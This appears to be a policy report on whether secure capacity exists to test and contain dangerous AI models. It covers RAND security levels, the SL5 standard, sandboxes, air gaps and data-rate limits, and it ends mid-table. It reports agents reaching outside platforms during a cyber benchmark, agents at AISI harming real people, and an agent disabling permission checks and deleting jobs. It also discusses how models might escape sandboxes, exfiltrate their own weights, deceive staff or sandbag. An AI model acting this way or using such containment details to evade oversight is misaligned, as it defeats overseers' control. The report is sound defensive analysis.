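# Is There Enough Secure Capacity to Test and Contain a Dangerous AI Model?

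## What is high-assurance testing of an AI model, and what does it need?

High-assurance testing means examining a possibly dangerous AI model in a place where strong evidence shows that nobody can steal the model and that the model cannot act on the outside world. Besides installing protections such as firewalls and locked server rooms, an organisation must show that they hold against a stated adversary, which might be a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or the model itself.

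AI developers do much of their testing in-house. Specialist organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular also run tests, as do government bodies, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Neither figure shows how many of these tests took place under high assurance, which a model with modest abilities does not need.

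### Why the test is itself hazardous

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so this year's frontier model may be ordinary next year. Lawmakers needed a more stable definition, and California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act each contain one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both.

Training a model produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model out of the developer's sight and retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies once they have spread. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals used from 2023, began as GPT-J 6B, a model with openly available weights. According to Hurel and colleagues, WormGPT's creator claimed to have trained it further on malware data.

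A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. Evaluators may ask the model expert questions. Increasingly, they also run it as an agent, giving it tools, such as a command line, and a task that takes many steps.

Safeguards make this measurement harder. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they usually add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. If a model refuses to help an evaluator with a cyberattack, the evaluator learns very little about whether it could have helped. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails can hide the full extent of what a model can do. Evaluators get a better estimate from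 a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, with the classifiers switched off. This estimate matters because someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away, and a persistent user may find a prompt that gets around the safeguards.

NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Testing whether safeguards hold under attack requires them to be switched on, so a thorough assessment may involve at least two versions of the same model.

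The helpful-only version is also the worst one to lose control of. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses it for a cyberattack. With an agent, no one involved has to be malicious. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI gave models a benchmark to measure their maximum cyber capability, and the models accessed Hugging Face, an outside platform where AI researchers share their work. The agency's later guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the tester has often removed those safeguards on purpose, so the test environment has to contain the model.

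### The two jobs of a facility

A facility for such tests has to keep thieves away from the weights and prevent the model from acting outside the facility. Hurel and colleagues distinguish what they call model misbehaviour, which arises from the model's own training or architecture, from deliberate attacks by people and accidental lapses in security. They concentrate on the risks from people, while the Australian guidance deals mainly with those from the model.

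Sources also use "containment" to mean different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, classifies protecting model weights as "containment". AISI, OpenAI and the Australian agency use "contain" to mean confining a model or its actions, which is closer to the everyday sense.

A model's weights can leak without any action by the model, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protections. Even a perfect sandbox around the model would not have prevented it, because the failure was in how people handled a file.

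The opposite failure occurred at AISI in July 2026, when agents under test took harmful action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying it had intentionally permitted internet access, so the agents had not broken out. The harm did not require anyone to copy the model's weights, and even the strongest security around those weights would not have prevented it.

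Containing a model and protecting its weights overlap when the model is capable enough that it might attack the computers it runs on and send its own weights out, because a leak in containment is then also a leak of weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field should do next. "AI self-attacks" of this kind came fifth on its list of the most cost-effective areas for work.

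### Four kinds of infrastructure

Air-gapped compute is a set of computers with no network connection to the outside, which prevents remote hackers from reaching the model and an AI agent from escaping over a network. An employee could still carry the model out on a storage drive. Air-gapping also makes some tests less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access and the evaluators must build an imitation of the internet.

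A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. A model's weights arrive encrypted, and the processor decrypts them only inside this area. The hardware also signs a statement of which code it is running, called an attestation, so that an outsider can check that the right program is handling the weights. Enclaves are therefore useful when the parties do not trust each other. Charnock and colleagues list them among the tools that might let evaluators study a model's inner workings without the developer handing over the weights. They add that such tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked enclave-based protection fourth in importance among AI security priorities. The experts ranked a separate project,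 a purpose-built, tamper-proof hardware module for weights, eighth.

An enclave protects the contents of the processor's memory but does not control what the model does with its output. If a program outside the enclave passes the model's commands to the internet, the enclave will not stop them from being carried out.

A weight-protecting facility is a data centre, or part of one, designed to make the theft of weights as hard as possible for people inside and outside the building. RAND, an American research organisation, grades such protection from SL1 (against amateur attackers) to SL5 (against top-priority operations by the most capable states). The SL5 standard includes a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a facility where systems with direct access to weights run. It differs from a secure enclave, which is a feature of a chip.

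The last kind is the sandboxed testbed. A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a running program or agent can reach, and a testbed is a sandbox filled with realistic tasks, tools and simulated networks. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design that has been widely adopted, including by CAISI, METR and Apollo Research. The model runs outside the sandbox, and the testing software executes the model's commands inside it. Evaluators set the level of isolation by choosing which tools the model may use, how hard it is to break out of the sandbox into the host computer, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. For high-risk tests, the toolkit offers virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer and give strong isolation.

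This design restricts what the model can do but doesn't change where its weights are stored. Outside evaluators often have only "black-box" access, meaning they send the model questions and read its answers, so the weights can stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator with an excellent sandbox may therefore have nowhere secure to store a model that attackers want to steal, because it has never needed to.

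| Infrastructure | Keeps thieves from the weights? | Keeps the model's actions inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped compute | From remote thieves; weaker against insiders | Yes, as long as the gap holds |
| Secure enclave | Yes, including from the machine's owner, if the hardware withstands attack | No |
| Weight-protecting facility | Yes; this is its purpose | Only where its network limits also stop the model's commands |
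| Sandboxed testbed | No | Yes, within the limits that evaluators set |

A high-assurance test of a very capable model will usually need several safeguards together, for instance a sandboxed testbed on air-gapped machines inside a facility that protects the model's weights.

### Existing, free and reachable in time

Discussions of whether there is enough capacity often mix up three questions: whether a suitable facility exists, whether it is free when the emergency comes, and whether a particular model can be moved into it in time.

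CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, according to NIST. This means that such testing is permitted and suggests that suitable rooms exist, but it doesn't establish how many computers they contain or who else is using them.

A facility can also exist but be unusable. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident, and did not announce until 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). In September the institute still had its staff and machines, but it had no capacity for the most dangerous cyber tests.

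Moving a model to a testing site is harder than copying a file. The site needs enough processors of a suitable type, and software that can run that particular model on them. The developer and the host must also agree on who may access the weights. If none of this is ready beforehand, the preparation takes time from an already short testing schedule. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators may get anything from less than a week before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had under a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a month-long transfer would have been no use to them, however good the receiving site was.

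### From warning sign to decision

The sequence begins when evidence suggests that a model may be more dangerous than its developer had allowed for. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* records that in August 2026 the company reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety policy. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. At that stage the model is on the developer's own research computers, which must already protect the weights and contain the model's actions, because an outside facility cannot help before anyone has noticed the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly places sandboxed environments in the research stage, before staff or customers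 use the model.

The evaluators then need access to the model. The developer may send the weights to another site, or the evaluators may travel to the developer or query the model remotely. Sending the weights creates a second copy that could be lost in transit and has to be guarded, so the receiving site must be able to protect it. If the weights stay where they are, the security of the test depends on the developer's building. A possible compromise is to send the weights to an enclave, where the host cannot read them.

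The test needs the sandboxed testbed, and an air gap if the evaluators think the model might defeat the sandbox's software. It also needs people who can stop it. *Securing AI testing environments* advises organisations to rehearse emergency shutdown and to give agents only short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. Deeper tests need stronger protection for the model's weights. "White-box" access, which lets evaluators inspect and retrain the model, allows a more accurate assessment but also exposes more of the model to theft.

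Somebody then has to judge the results. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes to work towards the same for AI, though it calls this an "aspirational north star". Judging results needs little computing, but it tends to lead to more testing, because surprising results have to be rerun and doubtful ones need new tests. The facility stays occupied during this time, so any count of available places should allow for it.

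The decision is either to release the model or to restrict it. A released model runs in ordinary commercial data centres with its safeguards switched back on, and its weights still need protection there unless the developer publishes them. Restricting a model frees the testbed for the next case, but the weights remain as dangerous as they were at the trigger. Unless the developer deletes every copy, they will occupy a weight-protecting facility for as long as they are worth stealing.

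## What do the published security levels require of a facility?

The five security levels come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). When it was published, several AI companies had promised stronger security for more dangerous models but had not specified what it would involve. RAND wanted developers and policymakers to have common terms for discussing it.

Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are common in everyday cybercrime, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, stealing a password or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. Others require the resources of a state or a similarly capable group. An intelligence agency might tamper with a supplier's equipment, read a computer's electromagnetic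 emissions from outside the room, or train an agent to get a job at the company. The list also includes military takeover. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods somewhere, and some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device.

The length of the list matters because defences against one route do little against another. A company that spends heavily on software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

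### Whom each level should stop

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can be OC4 in its routine work and OC5 against the few targets it cares about most. Experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for each class. RAND then placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it guards against. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

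| Level | Whom it should stop | What it adds to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random (OC1) | Restricted and logged access to the weights; login with a second factor; a standard cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; centrally managed encryption keys; security tests by an outside firm |
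| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Weights in a few central locations; interfaces that make copying hard; two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Physically separate storage for weights; a hardware limit on outgoing data; no phones or laptops nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; armed guards; nobody alone with the system |

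SL3 changes daily work considerably because it is the first level to cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system even at SL2. Under SL3, even authorised staff cannot simply read the weights as a file. Most of them use software that runs the model and returns its answers, while a smaller group may work freely on an isolated network in a guarded room. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, should approve each full copy. Sending a model to an outside testing facility means making such a copy, so an emergency transfer would need this approval.

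SL4 is stricter about outsiders. RAND's benchmark includes a clear policy that third parties never have access to the weights or the protected setup around them. A developer who followed this policy exactly could let outside evaluators send questions to the model but could not give them white-box access.

Several defences also move from software into hardware at SL4, because a capable state may know of many software flaws that the makers have not found. For the same reason, RAND calls for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 has two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

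Confidence in the defences falls as the levels rise. RAND defines each of the first four levels as a system that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but SL5 only as one that could "plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. It offers its lists of measures as benchmarks for comparison and says explicitly that they are not a complete standard or a compliance scheme. A developer could therefore install everything on a list and still lack the evidence that high assurance requires.

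### Inside an SL5 facility

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, is trying to turn the top level into detailed requirements. Its technical members include security engineers from frontier AI companies and specialists from government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in ten families. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026, and the Task Force updated it in June. The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so it states only what SL5 adds or changes. This first version covers only the measures that take years to prepare, and a complete SL5 facility would need many more.

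Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by infrastructure that a state has built over decades. The design against this attacker consists of nested zones.

The first zone, the "Red Zone", is physical and covers any room with a network path to protected information. These rooms are built to an applicable part of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that prevents anyone from following a colleague in. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

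Shielding keeps electromagnetic signals inside the room, and the racks that hold the weights need shielding of their own. The specified reduction is 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues say the extra shielding is needed because foreign states can extract information from these signals and an advanced model might be able to vary them to communicate.

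Under the standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification is a serious weakness for a facility meant to convince outsiders that a dangerous model is under control.

The SL5 Network runs inside the Red Zones and has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the link.

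Incoming data waits in a separate staging area while software screens it for material that could attack an AI model, and people review what the software flags. The screening covers evaluation data and treats jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) as forbidden content, even though evaluators need them to test whether the safeguards hold. A reviewer could let them through, but without a procedure agreed beforehand, the evaluators would lose time arguing about it. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

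The innermost zones are the Weight Enclaves, which are used for training the model, running it and researching its inner workings. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. Files too large for an enclave's limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted drives. Evaluators could run separate copies of a model in several enclaves, but they could not combine the processors in two buildings to run one copy.

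Someone must test and cryptographically sign each program before it can run in an enclave, and the AI chips block unsigned code. The standard also forbids interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types another. Evaluators who want to retrain a model or examine its internals would need to have their tools tested and signed in advance. That may take considerable work, because popular software for studying models gives users full access to the weights, which, as RAND noted, breaks even the SL3 rules on interfaces.

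The standard sorts the facility's personnel into five sensitivity levels, each with its own depth of vetting. Only those at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs a continuous escort. Two people must authorise any critical operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the highest level. Because private companies cannot carry out a government background investigation, the standard substitutes a disclosure form modelled on the government's, with interviews for the more sensitive posts. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be sufficient against a state.

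These rules make cleared staff scarce. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication, report that hardware in modern AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A testing site would be smaller than the largest of these and have fewer failures, but each visit by an outside technician would occupy someone with the highest clearance.

The remaining controls concern suppliers. The company keeps an inventory of its suppliers, checks parts for counterfeits, inspects critical components with techniques such as X-rays, and tests a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. A facility that suddenly needed more processors would have to check them this way before using them.

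### The limit on outgoing data

At the boundary of each Weight Enclave, hardware limits how much data can leave per second. The idea depends on a difference in size: the weights of a frontier model are very large, while the answers and results that people legitimately need are mostly small. The limit still works if a thief gets past every other defence and nobody notices, because copying the weights takes a minimum time:

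time in seconds = 8 × size of the weights in bytes ÷ limit in bits per second

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Transferring them would take about 185 days with a limit of 1 megabit per second, about 18 days with a limit of 10 megabits per second, and under four and a half hours over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second.

A thief may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND says that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size if the developer uses 16 bits per weight. Many models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, both reductions would shrink 2 terabytes to 125 gigabytes, which could be transferred under the 1-megabit limit in less than 12 days. RAND therefore advises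 developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size.

The table compares the limits in the 2024 benchmarks with the two examples above, for the full 2 terabytes and for a tenth of that amount.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 18 days | 2 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18 days |
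| 50 gigabytes per month (RAND, SL5) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5 percent of the weights per year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND, an option at SL3) | 570 years | 57 years |

SL3 looks strictest here only because its limit covers much less. It applies only to servers on which researchers may run any code. The SL4 limit covers all network connections of the protected setup. The SL5 limit covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including drives that people carry out, and several people must approve each removal.

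Even so, a limit of 1 megabit per second is about forty times higher than RAND's standard of 5 percent per year allows, which comes to about 25 kilobits per second for a 2-terabyte model. Thiergart and colleagues list the specific thresholds as an open question and leave each organisation to choose a limit that fits the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

Testing makes the choice harder, because an agent's commands have to leave the enclave to reach the testbed. At about six bytes per English word, 25 kilobits per second carries roughly 500 words a second. That limit would barely slow one agent, but a thousand agents sharing the link would get about half a word per second each. At 1 megabit per second, each would get about 20 words per second. The limit applies only to outgoing data, so results can return to the model at full speed.

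Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways of saving bandwidth, such as removing the model's "thinking" text before an answer leaves the enclave. Evaluators often want to read that text because it may reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming, so they would have to analyse it inside the enclave with signed software. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest letting the powerful model write only a high-level plan, which a less capable model outside the enclave carries out. This could work well for research, but not for a test of what the powerful model can do itself.

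The limit does not protect short secrets. A 256-bit encryption key passes through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a thief who has already stolen an encrypted drive may need only the key. A page of instructions for making a weapon takes a small fraction of a second. The methods used to train a model are also compact enough to get out, and employees carry some of them in memory. RAND finds in a later report that such know-how is far harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

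A model's outputs are also valuable in themselves. At 1 megabit per second, almost 11 gigabytes of text can leave in a day, and a competitor could use that text to train an imitation of the model. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count outputs among the assets that need protection.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group where the aim is to stop someone from taking a whole large model quickly. It doesn't show that a limit protects anything else, and it would no longer be a good argument for limits if small models became dangerous.

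### Standards for ordinary data centres

A government that chose an existing data centre to save time could rely less on the centre's security certificates than it might expect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concludes that these standards work for the environments they were written for, which do not include AI training.

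Conventional security concentrates on data entering and leaving the building, where a firewall can inspect it. This leaves a gap in a training cluster, where enormous amounts of data move between processors over fast connections that have no inspection points. Another gap is the protection of checkpoints, which developers save during training so that they can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and existing standards do not protect it well enough. A third gap is the small controllers that administrators use to restart and update machines remotely. An attacker who takes over this system may be able to spread through the whole cluster.

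The analysis covers single-owner data centres that only train models. A testing facility mostly runs finished models, so the traffic between its processors is a smaller concern unless evaluators retrain the model there. Saved copies and remote controllers are a problem in either case.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from a proven set of controls and writing additions for AI, as the SL5 standard does. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes developing a standard in phases. The first would record current best practice, and later ones would deal with sophisticated state attackers.

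In the United States, NIST's computer security staff and CAISI jointly published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, in July 2026. The comment period ended on 25 September. The draft divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, and compares the threats to each with those to scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has guidance. Its suggestions for high-security sites include limiting how fast data can pass through the gateways in either direction.

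The draft is an analysis with basic recommendations, and NIST intends to base later guidelines on it. It covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the site perimeter, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate effort, so a planner could not build a secure facility from the draft alone.

Other work is at an earlier public stage. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a CAISI framework for AI data centre security, and "AI705", which adapts the intelligence community's rules for secure rooms to AI data centres. The agenda gives only the subjects of the talks, not requirements that a builder could follow. The SL3 standard may be the most useful of these in an emergency, because far more existing buildings could plausibly reach SL3 than SL5. Until assessors have an agreed standard for each level, a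 claim that a facility "meets SL3" depends on the judgement of whoever makes it.

### Does protection against theft contain the model?

RAND's 2024 framework covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not the misuse of a model through its normal interface. It also assumes that most models have to be available online. Up to SL4, a developer can therefore store the weights very securely and still let the model send commands to the internet through a permitted interface. The Hugging Face and AISI incidents could both have occurred even if the weights had been protected at SL4.

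Even at SL5, the published definitions differ on whether the network must be isolated. RAND's benchmark allows a model's weights to be stored either on a completely isolated network or in a tamper-proof hardware module that runs the model but cannot release its weights. RAND expected developers to use such modules for all production systems, including those open to the public. Like a secure enclave, the module does not control what happens to the model's output. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for running trained models at SL5, is likewise meant to protect the model and its data from hostile states. In the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, an SL5 network has no outside connection. A government that ordered "SL5 testing capacity" would have to specify which definition it meant.

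Some defences against theft also keep a model contained, most obviously the air gap. The limit on outgoing data slows a model trying to send out its own weights just as it slows a human thief. At SL4, RAND also recommends testing the isolation with software that sits inside the protected setup and continually tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. This is close to what a model might do if it tried to escape.

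Two-person rules give some protection against a model that deceives or persuades an employee, since it would have to do the same to a second employee. The protection is weaker if both rely on the same misleading output from the model. Background checks, which provide much of the defense against human insiders, have no obvious equivalent for a model.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider. They expect the defences to overlap substantially with those against hostile states, but Version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned models. This omission matters most on the wider SL5 Network, outside the Weight Enclaves, where a testbed would go. AI writes and runs experiments there so that researchers can try out code that has not passed full human review. The air gap separates these experiments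 from the internet, but an agent that broke out of its sandbox could still find other teams' research, staff accounts and the systems that send instructions to the enclaves.

The first version of the SL5 standard calls for confined environments with limited privileges, but does not specify how strong the confinement must be or how quickly staff must be able to stop an agent. The NIST draft lists breakouts from containers and virtual machines, which are commonly used to build sandboxes, as a threat to AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson have in mind a malicious person who escapes into the host computer, but a capable agent could use the same flaws. A facility for dangerous tests would therefore need a second hard boundary, between the testbed and the rest of the air-gapped network. Neither RAND's levels nor the SL5 standard specifies this boundary.

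## How well protected are the models that AI developers hold today?

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that no frontier AI developer, including itself, could protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws. The statement is in an appendix to the company's 186-page risk report, and a security blogger discusses it in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

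The public evidence on developers' security consists of companies' promises, their statements about their current security, and outsiders' estimates. Promises may lapse, companies have reasons to overstate their security, and most of the outsiders have not inspected the computers. Anthropic also discloses more than its competitors. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June, and Anthropic got the highest mark for sharing information. The public therefore knows more about Anthropic's weaknesses than about its competitors', which may be just as bad or worse.

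### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL numbers do not correspond to RAND's SL numbers. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, equates ASL-4 with RAND's SL5.

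Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It described itself as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by organised criminals and corporate spies. In the same month it narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where the earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on this point even if every control works.

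The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons. ASL-3 addresses the danger that large numbers of people will use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Stein-Perlman objects that outsiders can often hack an insider's account, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. This objection seems right for theft in general, even if Anthropic is right about the danger ASL-3 addresses.

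By August 2026, Anthropic had listed ten controls on its model weights. Some resemble measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and SL4, such as a limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. According to the blogger, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether the limit on outgoing data applies everywhere.

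Several defences are recent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme that began in early April, when Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The programme shows that a developer can improve quickly if it stops other work. It also suggests that some fairly basic protections were incomplete for most of the first year of ASL-3.

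The risk report describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and staff noticed only because the jobs had vanished. An agent that copied model weights within the cluster might have gone unnoticed for longer, since copying removes nothing, although other controls could still have kept the copy from leaving. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their checks.

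Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as of 19 October 2026, sets a deadline of 1 July 2027 for completing most items on a list of security improvements. The list now includes the physical security of data centres, because the company is building more of its own. Anthropic has also built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security, chiefly to learn how much an air gap would reduce productivity. The prototype did not include equally strong physical security. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run trained models in isolated environments "in the near future". Such environments would be useful for testing, which mostly requires a safe place to run a trained model.

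### From commitment to recommendation

The 2025 policy also contained a more ambitious promise that, before AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic would introduce an ASL-4 standard to protect its weights from state-level attackers. Stein-Perlman knew of no other company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and doubted that Anthropic was on track to do so.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, ended this commitment. For each dangerous capability, the policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and another for what the whole industry should do. Security against states is in the industry column, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps this arrangement, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

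For AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, the industry column recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". In its own column, Anthropic names no RAND level but promises, among other things, to research unconventional ways to achieve much higher security and to keep central logs of all critical development work.

Even the recommended level, SL4, seems too low for its purpose. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that stolen weights would not help anyone cause a catastrophe, even teams backed by top-tier states. Such states would probably make it a top priority to steal a model that could automate AI research, but SL4 protects only against their routine operations.

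Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests often left the company unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for joint action. The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements, and cited RAND's judgement that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The company said that defining the upper levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the policy's spirit.

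Anthropic defends not committing to SL4 with an argument about competition rather than with RAND's judgement, which dates from 2024 and concerns SL5. It argues that if a careful developer stops to build defences while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses influence. Stein-Perlman, though critical of the companies' security, accepted part of this argument in 2025, agreeing that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, because less careful companies would be rushing ahead. But Stein-Perlman wanted any company that made this choice to be substantially more secure than its competitors, prepare to demonstrate it, and say openly that the overall situation was bad.

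In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the new policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to give a good argument but decides for itself whether the argument is good. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause.

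How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was, and the 2025 policy already allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. The new policy keeps some conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing AI that automates research, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument in line with the industry column. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which some developers are careless, which is also when theft may be easiest.

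*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. By Anthropic's own reckoning, it now needs roughly SL4 security, but it has not promised to provide it. On 30 November the company announced a voluntary six-week delay to its next model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

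### The other developers

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman compared companies' statements, soon after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Stein-Perlman considered SL3 appropriate for such models, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. The table gives the positions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI at that time.

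| Developer | What it had promised | What it said it had | Stein-Perlman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
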